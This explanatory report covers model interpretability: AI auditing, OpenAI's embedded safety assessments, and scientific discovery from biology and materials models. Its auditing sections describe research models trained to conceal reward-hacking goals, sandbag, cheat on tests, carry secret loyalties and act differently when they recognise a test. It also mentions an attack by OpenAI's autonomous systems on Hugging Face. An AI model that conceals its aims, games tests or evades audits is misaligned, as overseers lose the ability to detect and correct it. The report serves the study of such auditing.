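1. Form a suspicion from the model's behaviour. Its advice on two treaties, say, seems oddly generous to Russia.
2. Look for an internal signal. The auditor compares the features active in those answers with the features active when the model discusses similar treaties between other countries, or trains a probe to tell the two apart.
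3. Turn the suspect feature down and ask the same questions again.
4. As a control, turn an unrelated feature down by a similar amount and ask them once more.
5. Report what changed, how confident the auditor is, and which other explanations remain.

If the bias fades in step 3 but not in step 4, the feature probably helps cause it. The control is necessary because any large change to the activations can alter a model's answers. An audit can also start inside the model, when an unexpected feature gives the auditor an idea for a question.

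### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test of auditors is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026).

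The fourth team, which lost, could only question the model, while the other three could also examine its internals and search its training data. The extra access looks valuable, but the game doesn't show how much the internals contributed. The training data included documents about the flaws, so a team could learn a great deal from an ordinary text search. One loss is also very little evidence, since the team may just have been unlucky.

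In another game from 2025, the auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Questioning the models was not enough to tell which ones were sandbagging.

### A benchmark for auditing tools

Games with human players are hard to repeat, because a player who has heard the answer can't play the same game again. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia or opposition to AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, and ended up with 56 models.

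The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table gives the results for chat alone, the three best tools and the most harmful one.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviours found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, from prompts by the helper | 53.2% |
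| The helper writes the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations, though they need more control over the text format than a chat window allows. Steering towards honesty backfired because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

Five of the tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering and two ways of turning activations into words. How much they helped depended on how the model had been trained. The next table shows the average change in the agent's success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

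| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training not to confess | Stronger training not to confess |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From example conversations | No clear change | −3.8 |

The internal tools therefore helped the agent with the easiest models but slightly hindered it with the models that concealed the most, which are the ones a safety auditor should care about. Sheshadri and colleagues' autoencoder, which used a feature dictionary from Goodfire, made little difference for any type of model.

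The autoencoder helped in some cases. By chatting alone, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features for regulation and criticism of government helped it choose what to ask. But two of the tools that use a helper model each succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

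Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability and had no obvious reason to make these tools look bad, so the result deserves to be taken seriously. A better auditor might still do more with the tools, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger one might have seen what the programming features implied. But planted behaviours tend to leave clear traces in a model, so a naturally occurring fault could be harder to find from the inside.

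Tools that describe activations in words look more promising than lists of features. One was among the two strongest internal tools in AuditBench. On another benchmark, the text-producing autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could help an agent succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. That would matter to an outside auditor, since a developer may be reluctant to share the data. But this benchmark covered only one misaligned model, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

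Internal access should also be worth more when a model's written reasoning reveals less. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an audit of models with planted biases, in which researchers counted how often each model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning. Questioning alone found the bias more often in models that mentioned it more, with a correlation of 0.79. If newer models do more reasoning without writing it out, as Anthropic has found with Claude Mythos 5.2, questioning may become less effective.

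### How much confidence a clean audit justifies

Detection rates like these limit what an auditor can honestly report. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden aim, and hires an auditor who finds 58% of such aims and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is:

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

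For the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was only 22%. A clean result from an auditor with that success rate would lower the chance of a hidden behavior from 10% to 8%.

AuditBench doesn't penalise false alarms, which auditors do raise in practice. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent can succeed with only one correct guess in ten. A developer would have to investigate all ten. Buyers of an auditing tool could ask the vendor to test it on a mix of unaltered models and the AuditBench models, which are free to download.

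### Models that recognise a test

A model's ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, can make an audit's results too favourable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes for real and in 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 60% of an auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, less than half the rate in real use. Aranguri and Bloom reported a distortion of this kind in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which Goodfire published in May 2026. ("Verbalized" means that the model mentions the test in writing.)

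The size of the distortion is hard to measure. An auditor could compare the answers in which a model mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't, but the most obvious tests may also contain the most blatant requests. The model would refuse those anyway, so the auditor might wrongly attribute the refusals to the model's awareness of being tested.

Steering avoids the problem of models behaving differently in tests, because the auditor can make the same request with and without the model's internal signal for being in a test. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, when it believed it was in a test. Steering made the model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test.

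A direction that represents "this is a test" may overlap with one that represents "this is suspicious". Turning it down could then make a model less wary of harmful requests in general, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had been behaving well only when it detected a test. Turning down unrelated directions is a useful control for general damage, but it can't rule out this overlap.

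Probes have a similar weakness. If an auditor's examples of tests tend to use invented company names, for instance, the probe may just learn to recognise invented names. In June, Aranguri proposed monitoring a model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. These could reveal that a model came close to mentioning a test, even if its output never mentions one.

Asking a model whether it is in a test suggests that it is, so questioning is a poor substitute for examining the model's internals. Evaluation awareness may therefore be the best argument for internal access. Anthropic used such access in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which found unspoken awareness of tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their tool's descriptions with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. Such checks are essential because the tool's training doesn't directly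 reward true descriptions. Developers can report a confirmed finding in the system card they publish with a new model, so that readers know good safety scores may partly reflect the model's recognition of tests.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Outside auditors have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the fault behind this summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

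After details of the attack emerged, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", as NPR recounts in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The terms appear in OpenAI's text, which Mowshowitz quotes, and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

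| Assessor | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected models, including versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR, a research non-profit | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
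| Transluce, a research non-profit | Do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What is going wrong inside models in training, and how can OpenAI fix it? | Model internals, which it analyses with its own platform |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.

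Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

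Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's terms may resemble those for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

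Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict moves between an auditor and the company it audits.

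Unlike the other three assessors, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some of its findings. Goodfire calls this kind of investigation "model forensics". Forensics may use the same methods as an independent evaluation, which helps outsiders decide whether to believe a developer, but its purpose is to help the developer find the cause of a fault.

Goodfire would also be awkwardly placed to evaluate OpenAI independently, because OpenAI had discussed buying it only months earlier and, as The Information notes, OpenAI's rival Anthropic backs Goodfire. Yet Goodfire's is the only one of the four assignments that focuses on model internals. The more independent assessors seem likely to rely mostly on what models do and write and on OpenAI's records, so the programme may produce little independent evidence from interpretability.

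### Objections to the terms

Critics have mostly complained about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

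OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that it falls short and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused.

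On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be of little use to the public, but OpenAI could still point out that it had let assessors in.

### Whether an auditor can sell bad news

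Auditors can sell developers private reports of problems in their models. A developer that learns early about a fault in its training data can fix it cheaply, and it has good reason to hire the same firm again. It has much less reason to pay for a public report, because bad findings can drive away customers or invite regulation. A firm that depends on the developer's fees may start to soften its descriptions of serious problems, even if nobody asks it to.

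Working without payment removes only part of this pressure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI decides how much access to give, so an assessor that publishes a harsh report could get less access next time. But a group such as Apollo or Transluce would lose its reputation if it approved a model that later caused a disaster. Apollo's public complaint also shows that an assessor can criticise OpenAI's terms while the work is still going on.

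Auditors in other fields face the same conflict, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows many of its rules from independent auditing in high-stakes industries. It proposes that evaluators check specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. Readers could then see which claims had failed, which would make it harder to play down bad results. It would also help if someone other than the developer chose the auditor and decided what access it needed.

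Under Transluce's terms, disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee could act on a serious fault in an internal-only model. Transluce could not tell the public about the fault, even though Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise in models that developers have not yet released.

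## Extracting scientific knowledge from biology and materials models

In biology and materials science, companies examine models to learn about the world as well as about the models themselves. A model that can identify blood samples from people with Alzheimer's disease must rely on some pattern in the blood, possibly one that no scientist has noticed. Goodfire counts scientific discovery as one of its platform's two main uses.

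Most of this work uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. A foundation model for biology processes DNA or proteins much as a language model processes text. The usual procedure is:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations to get a dictionary of features.
2. Compare each feature with databases of known biology. For example, a feature that is active only where proteins bind zinc gets the label "zinc binding".
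3. Set aside the features that match nothing in the databases.
4. Look at where one of these features is active and guess what it represents.
5. Test the guess on independent data or in a laboratory.

The features labelled in step 2 match known biology, such as the fact that proteins bind zinc. They are good evidence that the dictionary has captured real biology, but any new discovery has to come from the later steps, and few projects have completed step 5.

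### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn something new from a model's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for ideas that people don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. (One of the researchers was Tom McGrath, now at Goodfire.)

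They did not use a sparse autoencoder. AlphaZero considers many lines of play before it moves, so they compared its activations *a* along the line it chose with those along lines it rejected. They looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied this condition at every step:

v · a(chosen line) > v · a(rejected line)

Such a direction may represent the reason for the choice, for example gaining space. The researchers filtered the directions twice. They first kept only those whose example positions could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6%. They then removed the 27% of the rest that AlphaZero's own games did not consistently account for better than human games did.

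Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The four players solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the concepts and 24 of 52 after. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing and then retreats the bishop, which later makes a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four plans at first and two of four afterwards. Another player did worse on one concept after studying it.

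The test was small and had no control group. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have picked up its general style rather than the particular concepts. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues ran a suitable control on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's example positions than from random ones, but they did not repeat this control with the grandmasters.

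The last step of the procedure is also easy in chess, because a strong program can evaluate a new idea in seconds, whereas testing one in biology may take months of laboratory work.

### Features of protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns which amino acids tend to occur together in natural proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and compared their features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database. Up to 2,548 of the roughly 10,000 features in a layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. No layer had more than 46 matching neurons, and those covered only 15 concepts.

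With that many features and concepts, each layer has over four million possible pairs, so some will match by chance. Simon and Zou therefore required each match to hold on a second set of proteins. They also repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of the copy's features each tracked a single type of amino acid, but none matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, so the original matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

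The labels can still be too broad. One feature is active at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase, a type of enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. The relevant part of the enzyme is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covers only about 1% of it and would have an F1 score of about 2%. Simon and Zou counted that part as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raises the score to 100%. This is a sensible way to score a very specific feature, but the label "tyrosine recombinase" doesn't describe what is special about the two positions.

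Across all layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The others could represent undiscovered biology, known biology missing from the database, or nothing meaningful. One unmatched group represented glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes.

The most practical use of such features so far is to fill gaps in databases. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) found at least 491 missing labels in a standard classification of protein structures. They also matched 8,077 poorly understood proteins, known only from DNA in environmental samples, to already characterised proteins. These results provide new information about particular proteins, but they extend existing categories.

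The basic result has held up well. InterPLM later appeared in the journal *Nature Methods*. In the MIT paper *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also found such features. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) used features of ESM-2 to recover known causes of a protein's stability in heat and its location in the cell. Some features that helped with the predictions had no known function, and Adams and colleagues suggest that these reflect unknown mechanisms.

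Those suggestions still need testing, and so do similar ones for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features for known sources of stability, such as disulfide bonds. It also reports amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. A laboratory could replace those amino acids and measure whether the nanobody becomes less stable.

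*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements. Proteins lost more function in experiments when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. The researchers had not used those experiments to find the features, so this is good evidence that the features are related to protein function. However, they had chosen features that matched known biology.

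### Unstable features and automatic labels

If a feature represents a fact about proteins, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find it too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) checked this for Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein shapes, by comparing three autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points.

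For each known concept, they took the feature that matched it best in each layer and looked for the same feature in the other two autoencoders. Features for a type of amino acid appeared in both of the others 56% of the time. Features that matched functional annotations, which are of more interest to a drug company, did so only 15% of the time. A company that trains one autoencoder will therefore miss features that another would have found, and can't assume that an unfamiliar feature would appear again if it trained a second.

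Jedryszek and Crook also studied the cost of automatic labelling. They showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five short stretches of protein. A given feature was active in four of them, and the model had to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They tested 141 features and then calculated how much effort two filters would have saved:

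| Features tested | Number tested | Number that passed | Tests per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Only those stable across the three autoencoders | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Only those active mostly on one type of amino acid | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |

Choosing stable features cut the cost per passing feature from $1.69 to $0.33, but the simple filter found more features and needs no extra autoencoders. It works well partly because the language model was mostly comparing amino acids. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted picked the odd one out 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the language model. Of the 17 features that passed, 16 would also have passed if the rule had replaced the language model as judge. Jedryszek and Crook noticed the simple filter's advantage on the same features they used to measure it, so somebody should repeat the comparison on new ones.

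The language model also described each feature in a sentence, which the researchers checked against the databases. The descriptions gave the right type of amino acid for all 17 features, but the right biological context for only 11 of the 16 the researchers could test. A description can therefore sound convincing, and even predict fairly well where a feature is active, when only the part about the amino acid is true.

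Some descriptions were very specific. One feature was active on a particular amino acid in 9 of the 23 copies of a pattern found in kinases, a large family of enzymes and common drug targets. The stability filter would have removed four of the five functional-site features that the researchers counted, including this one. All the patterns were already well known.

Judging all 2,048 features in the dictionary would cost about $420. A company that can afford laboratory tests can afford this, so it has little reason to filter out unstable features at this stage. Its main expense comes later, when it has to decide which guesses to test.

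### The genome model Evo 2

Evo 2, a model of DNA from the non-profit Arc Institute, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA) from all forms of life. In February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* described the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version. Some features marked the boundaries of genes, and others marked the coils and sheets that proteins fold into, even though Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. The paper on the model, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and includes this analysis.

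In August 2025 Goodfire reported finding the tree of life in Evo 2. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a sales page, describes the tree as a manifold, roughly a curved surface on which related species lie close together. The finding was a rediscovery, and Goodfire could recognise the tree because biologists already had it. It does show that a model can organise species by ancestry without labels, and a similar map might help place a poorly understood microbe.

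One of Evo 2's features seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. It worked well on some genomes, but on others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636. A small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

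This is a respectable score for a feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but the conventional tool is the better choice for biologists who want to find them. The study also combined the predictions of several DNA models, without examining any features, and found 22 likely prophages that were missing from the reference data.

In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026) found a similar gap on another task. Software that detects large insertions and deletions in a person's DNA produces some false positives, which a second program can filter out. A standard classifier using 15 hand-designed measurements reached an F1 score of 95.7%. Classifiers using Evo 2's features reached 91% to 92%, below the software's 93.8% with no filter.

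The comparison is somewhat unfair to Evo 2, which received only the DNA sequence. The hand-made measurements included how many readings of the DNA supported each change, which is very useful for spotting errors. Evo 2's features were still interesting. One was active almost exclusively on deletions of Alu elements, a common and already well-known type of repeated DNA, although the autoencoder had no labels for them.

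Steering could be more useful in a DNA model than in a chatbot. Chatbot users can usually get better results with less effort by writing a prompt, but a model that accepts only DNA can't take an instruction like "make this protein more stable." So far Goodfire reports only early signs that steering Evo 2 works, and describes it as considerably harder than steering a language model.

### Biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease

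Goodfire's strongest claim to a discovery concerns Pleiades, a model from the neuroscience company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from human DNA, including fragments that dying cells release into the blood. It also takes account of methylation, the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. Prima Mente used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease in blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease, but didn't know which signals the model relied on.

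Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, examines what the model Pleiades relies on to diagnose Alzheimer's. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, as earlier studies of Alzheimer's had suggested.

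They then built a much simpler classifier without the neural network. They computed seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. Finally, they tested the classifier on 25 people from a different group.

The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.

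| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably does better than guessing, but with only 25 people, the intervals are very wide and overlap too much to establish that it is better than methylation.

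Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect sample handling rather than the disease, for example if patients' blood sat longer in the laboratory. The classifier also worked on a second group of people, which makes this explanation less likely, but only slightly because the group was so small. It did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on Parkinson's samples too.

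Nobody had systematically explored fragment length in Alzheimer's research, but researchers were already using it to detect cancer. Someone could therefore have found the same signal without examining Pleiades, by trying the simple classifier on each kind of measurement in turn, as Goodfire did for comparison. But a hypothesis chosen beforehand is more trustworthy than the best of several attempts on the same 25 people. Goodfire also relied partly on the model to choose which lengths to measure. Some of them match the known length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools in a cell's nucleus, which makes the result a little more plausible.

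Goodfire is premature in advertising the work as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The January article describes the work as an early proof of concept and says validation in larger groups is under way. In a customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, Goodfire promises a publication with the results of experimental tests. The claim will be much more credible if the signal holds up in several hundred people.

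### Explanations for 4.2 million genetic variants

ClinVar is a public database of differences in people's DNA and how they affect health. About 2 million of its 4.2 million entries are "variants of uncertain significance", so a genetic test often doesn't give a patient a clear answer. In April 2026, Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* presented a tool built with the Mayo Clinic to help interpret these variants.

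The tool uses probes on Evo 2 and needs no feature dictionary. One probe predicts whether a variant causes disease. Others detect known biological features, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins genetic messages. The tool runs these probes on both the normal DNA and the variant, records which predictions change, and gives the changes to a language model, which writes an explanation.

The disease probe's AUROC was 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants, higher than that of existing methods. Its AUROC was 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. According to the preprint, *EVEE*, the probe's performance carried over to laboratory measurements of mutations in four genes, including the cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which provides outside evidence for its predictions.

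However, the 0.997 figure comes from variants with known effects, and doctors need help with the uncertain ones. Those are probably harder to classify, since experts would already have classified many of the easy cases.

There is less evidence for the explanations. An LLM judge rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average for 154 well-understood variants, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from only basic information about the variant, so the probes evidently add something. But the judge assessed whether the explanations agreed with accepted biology, and uncertain variants often have no accepted explanation to compare with. A plausible but wrong explanation could mislead a doctor more than a score alone would, and Goodfire says experts should review every explanation.

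The tool can't discover a new type of mechanism, because its probes detect only features that biologists have already labelled. Goodfire suggests adding sparse autoencoders to look for other features. The tool can still produce a new hypothesis about a particular variant in familiar terms, which may be more useful to a patient without a diagnosis than a new feature with no name.

### A search for new materials

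In materials science, Goodfire used a model's internals to improve a search for semiconductors with a band gap of 4 to 6 electronvolts, the range its partner Radical AI wanted. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry a current. Radical AI combines AI models with robotic laboratories to find new materials.

The researchers started with MatterGen, a model that turns random noise into a crystal structure over many small steps. Even after fine-tuning for the target, only 15% of its suggestions had a suitable band gap. Only 6.5% had a suitable band gap and were also stable, different from the rest of the batch and not already known.

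Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, from April 2026, describes the improvement:

1. Train a probe on MatterGen's activations to predict the band gap of the finished material.
2. At each step, compare the predicted band gap before and after the proposed change.
3. Accept the change if the prediction moves closer to the target.
4. If it moves further away, accept the change only sometimes, and less often the worse it is.

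The search produced about 30% more usable candidates in the target range (27% according to one passage). The 30% increase raises the share of suggestions that were usable from 6.5% to about 8.4%.

A company could also get more candidates by running the ordinary model for longer and discarding the failures. Whether the new search takes less computing time depends on how much the probe and the rejected steps add, which Goodfire does not report. Its main advantage may be that it didn't make the suggestions less varied, whereas pushing MatterGen harder towards the target does.

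The researchers estimated the materials' properties by computer. They don't report making any of the materials, although Radical AI has the laboratories to try. The search also produced no new knowledge about band gaps. It is a better way to generate candidate materials, and is closer to probes and steering than to scientific discovery.

### Partners, customers and proof

Only one of Goodfire's four scientific partners, Prima Mente, is clearly a customer. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists it among the company's first customers.

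| Work | Partner | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 features | Arc Institute | None disclosed | *Nature*, 2026 |
| Alzheimer's biomarkers | Prima Mente | Customer, price not disclosed | Company article, with a paper promised |
| Genetic variants | Mayo Clinic | None disclosed | Preprint, under peer review in April 2026 |
| Materials search | Radical AI | None disclosed | Company article |

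A company like Prima Mente has a good reason to pay for interpretability work. It had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time, and Goodfire says Prima Mente needed to narrow them down before it could test them and move towards regulatory approval. Radical AI can presumably afford such work, since it had raised $55 million, according to Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability*.

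Discoveries may also help attract investors. Goodfire published the Alzheimer's work eight days before it announced a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. If such work helps raise money on that scale, it can be worth doing even if it earns little in fees.

A buyer could test the method's value by comparing two equally long lists of candidates. The vendor would choose one by examining the model, and a statistician with the same data and budget would choose the other. The laboratory would then test both lists without knowing which was which. If the vendor's list contained clearly more successes, the vendor would have a strong argument for its price. None of Goodfire's four projects included such a test.

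Researchers searching for unlabelled features in a protein model face the same problem as those searching for hidden aims in a language model, since neither have labelled examples of what they want to find. Better ways to recognise meaningful but unfamiliar features could help with both. But the commercial projects have put little effort into recognising such features. The tools for genetic variants and materials use probes for known properties, and the Alzheimer's features turned out to track length, which was already a familiar property.

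## Judging whether understanding models gives an AI developer a competitive edge

Drug and materials companies examine models to learn about blood or crystals, while developers of general AI models examine their own products, and some expect to make money from what they learn. To gain a competitive edge, a developer needs something its rivals lack, at least for a while. A method that cuts costs for every developer may make them all money, but it leaves their relative positions unchanged.

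### Amodei's argument

The strongest published claim that interpretability gives a developer a competitive edge is in Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay extra for decisions they can explain. He argued that companies keep AI out of much high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. A developer that could set those limits could sell to customers its rivals can't serve. He also hoped that developers who could see inside a model would be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

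The passage is partly a challenge, since Amodei told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. If they did, Anthropic's advantage would shrink, but he would presumably be pleased, since most of the essay is about safety. Investors can learn from the passage what Anthropic meant to try, but it is poor evidence that the plan would work. A month earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei had cited Anthropic's early spending on interpretability as proof of its commitment to safety, arguing that the work had no commercial value.

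Amodei also set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." That year is a few weeks away, and the weak results from internal tools in AuditBench are not encouraging.

Researchers at the three big developers have since said little about beating competitors. Lindsey's team at Anthropic and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind plan to work on safety and practical research problems. In his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, accepts that less ambitious approaches may bring more immediate value. He still argues for understanding networks completely, partly because that makes it much easier to work out what is going on. These sources are researchers explaining their priorities, and the companies' sales staff might describe the work differently.

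### Cheaper safeguards

To show an edge here, a developer would need to get the same protection as its rivals for less money. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic estimated that the successor, which starts with a probe on the model's activations, adds about 1%. If nothing else changed, the total bill would fall from 1.237 to 1.01 times the cost of running the model alone, or by about 18%, which is enough to matter when developers compete on price. Part of the saving comes from using a cascade, which a developer could also build with a small text classifier instead of a probe.

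The saving from its probes doesn't give Anthropic much of an edge, because Google has similar ones and both companies have published their designs. A newcomer such as Reflection AI could compare the published versions and build its own.

### Faster debugging

The best evidence would come from giving two equally good teams the same faulty model, letting only one of them examine its internals, and counting the days and training runs each needed to fix it. Goodfire's experiments on preference data and the AuditBench experiments with agents come closest to this, with mixed results.

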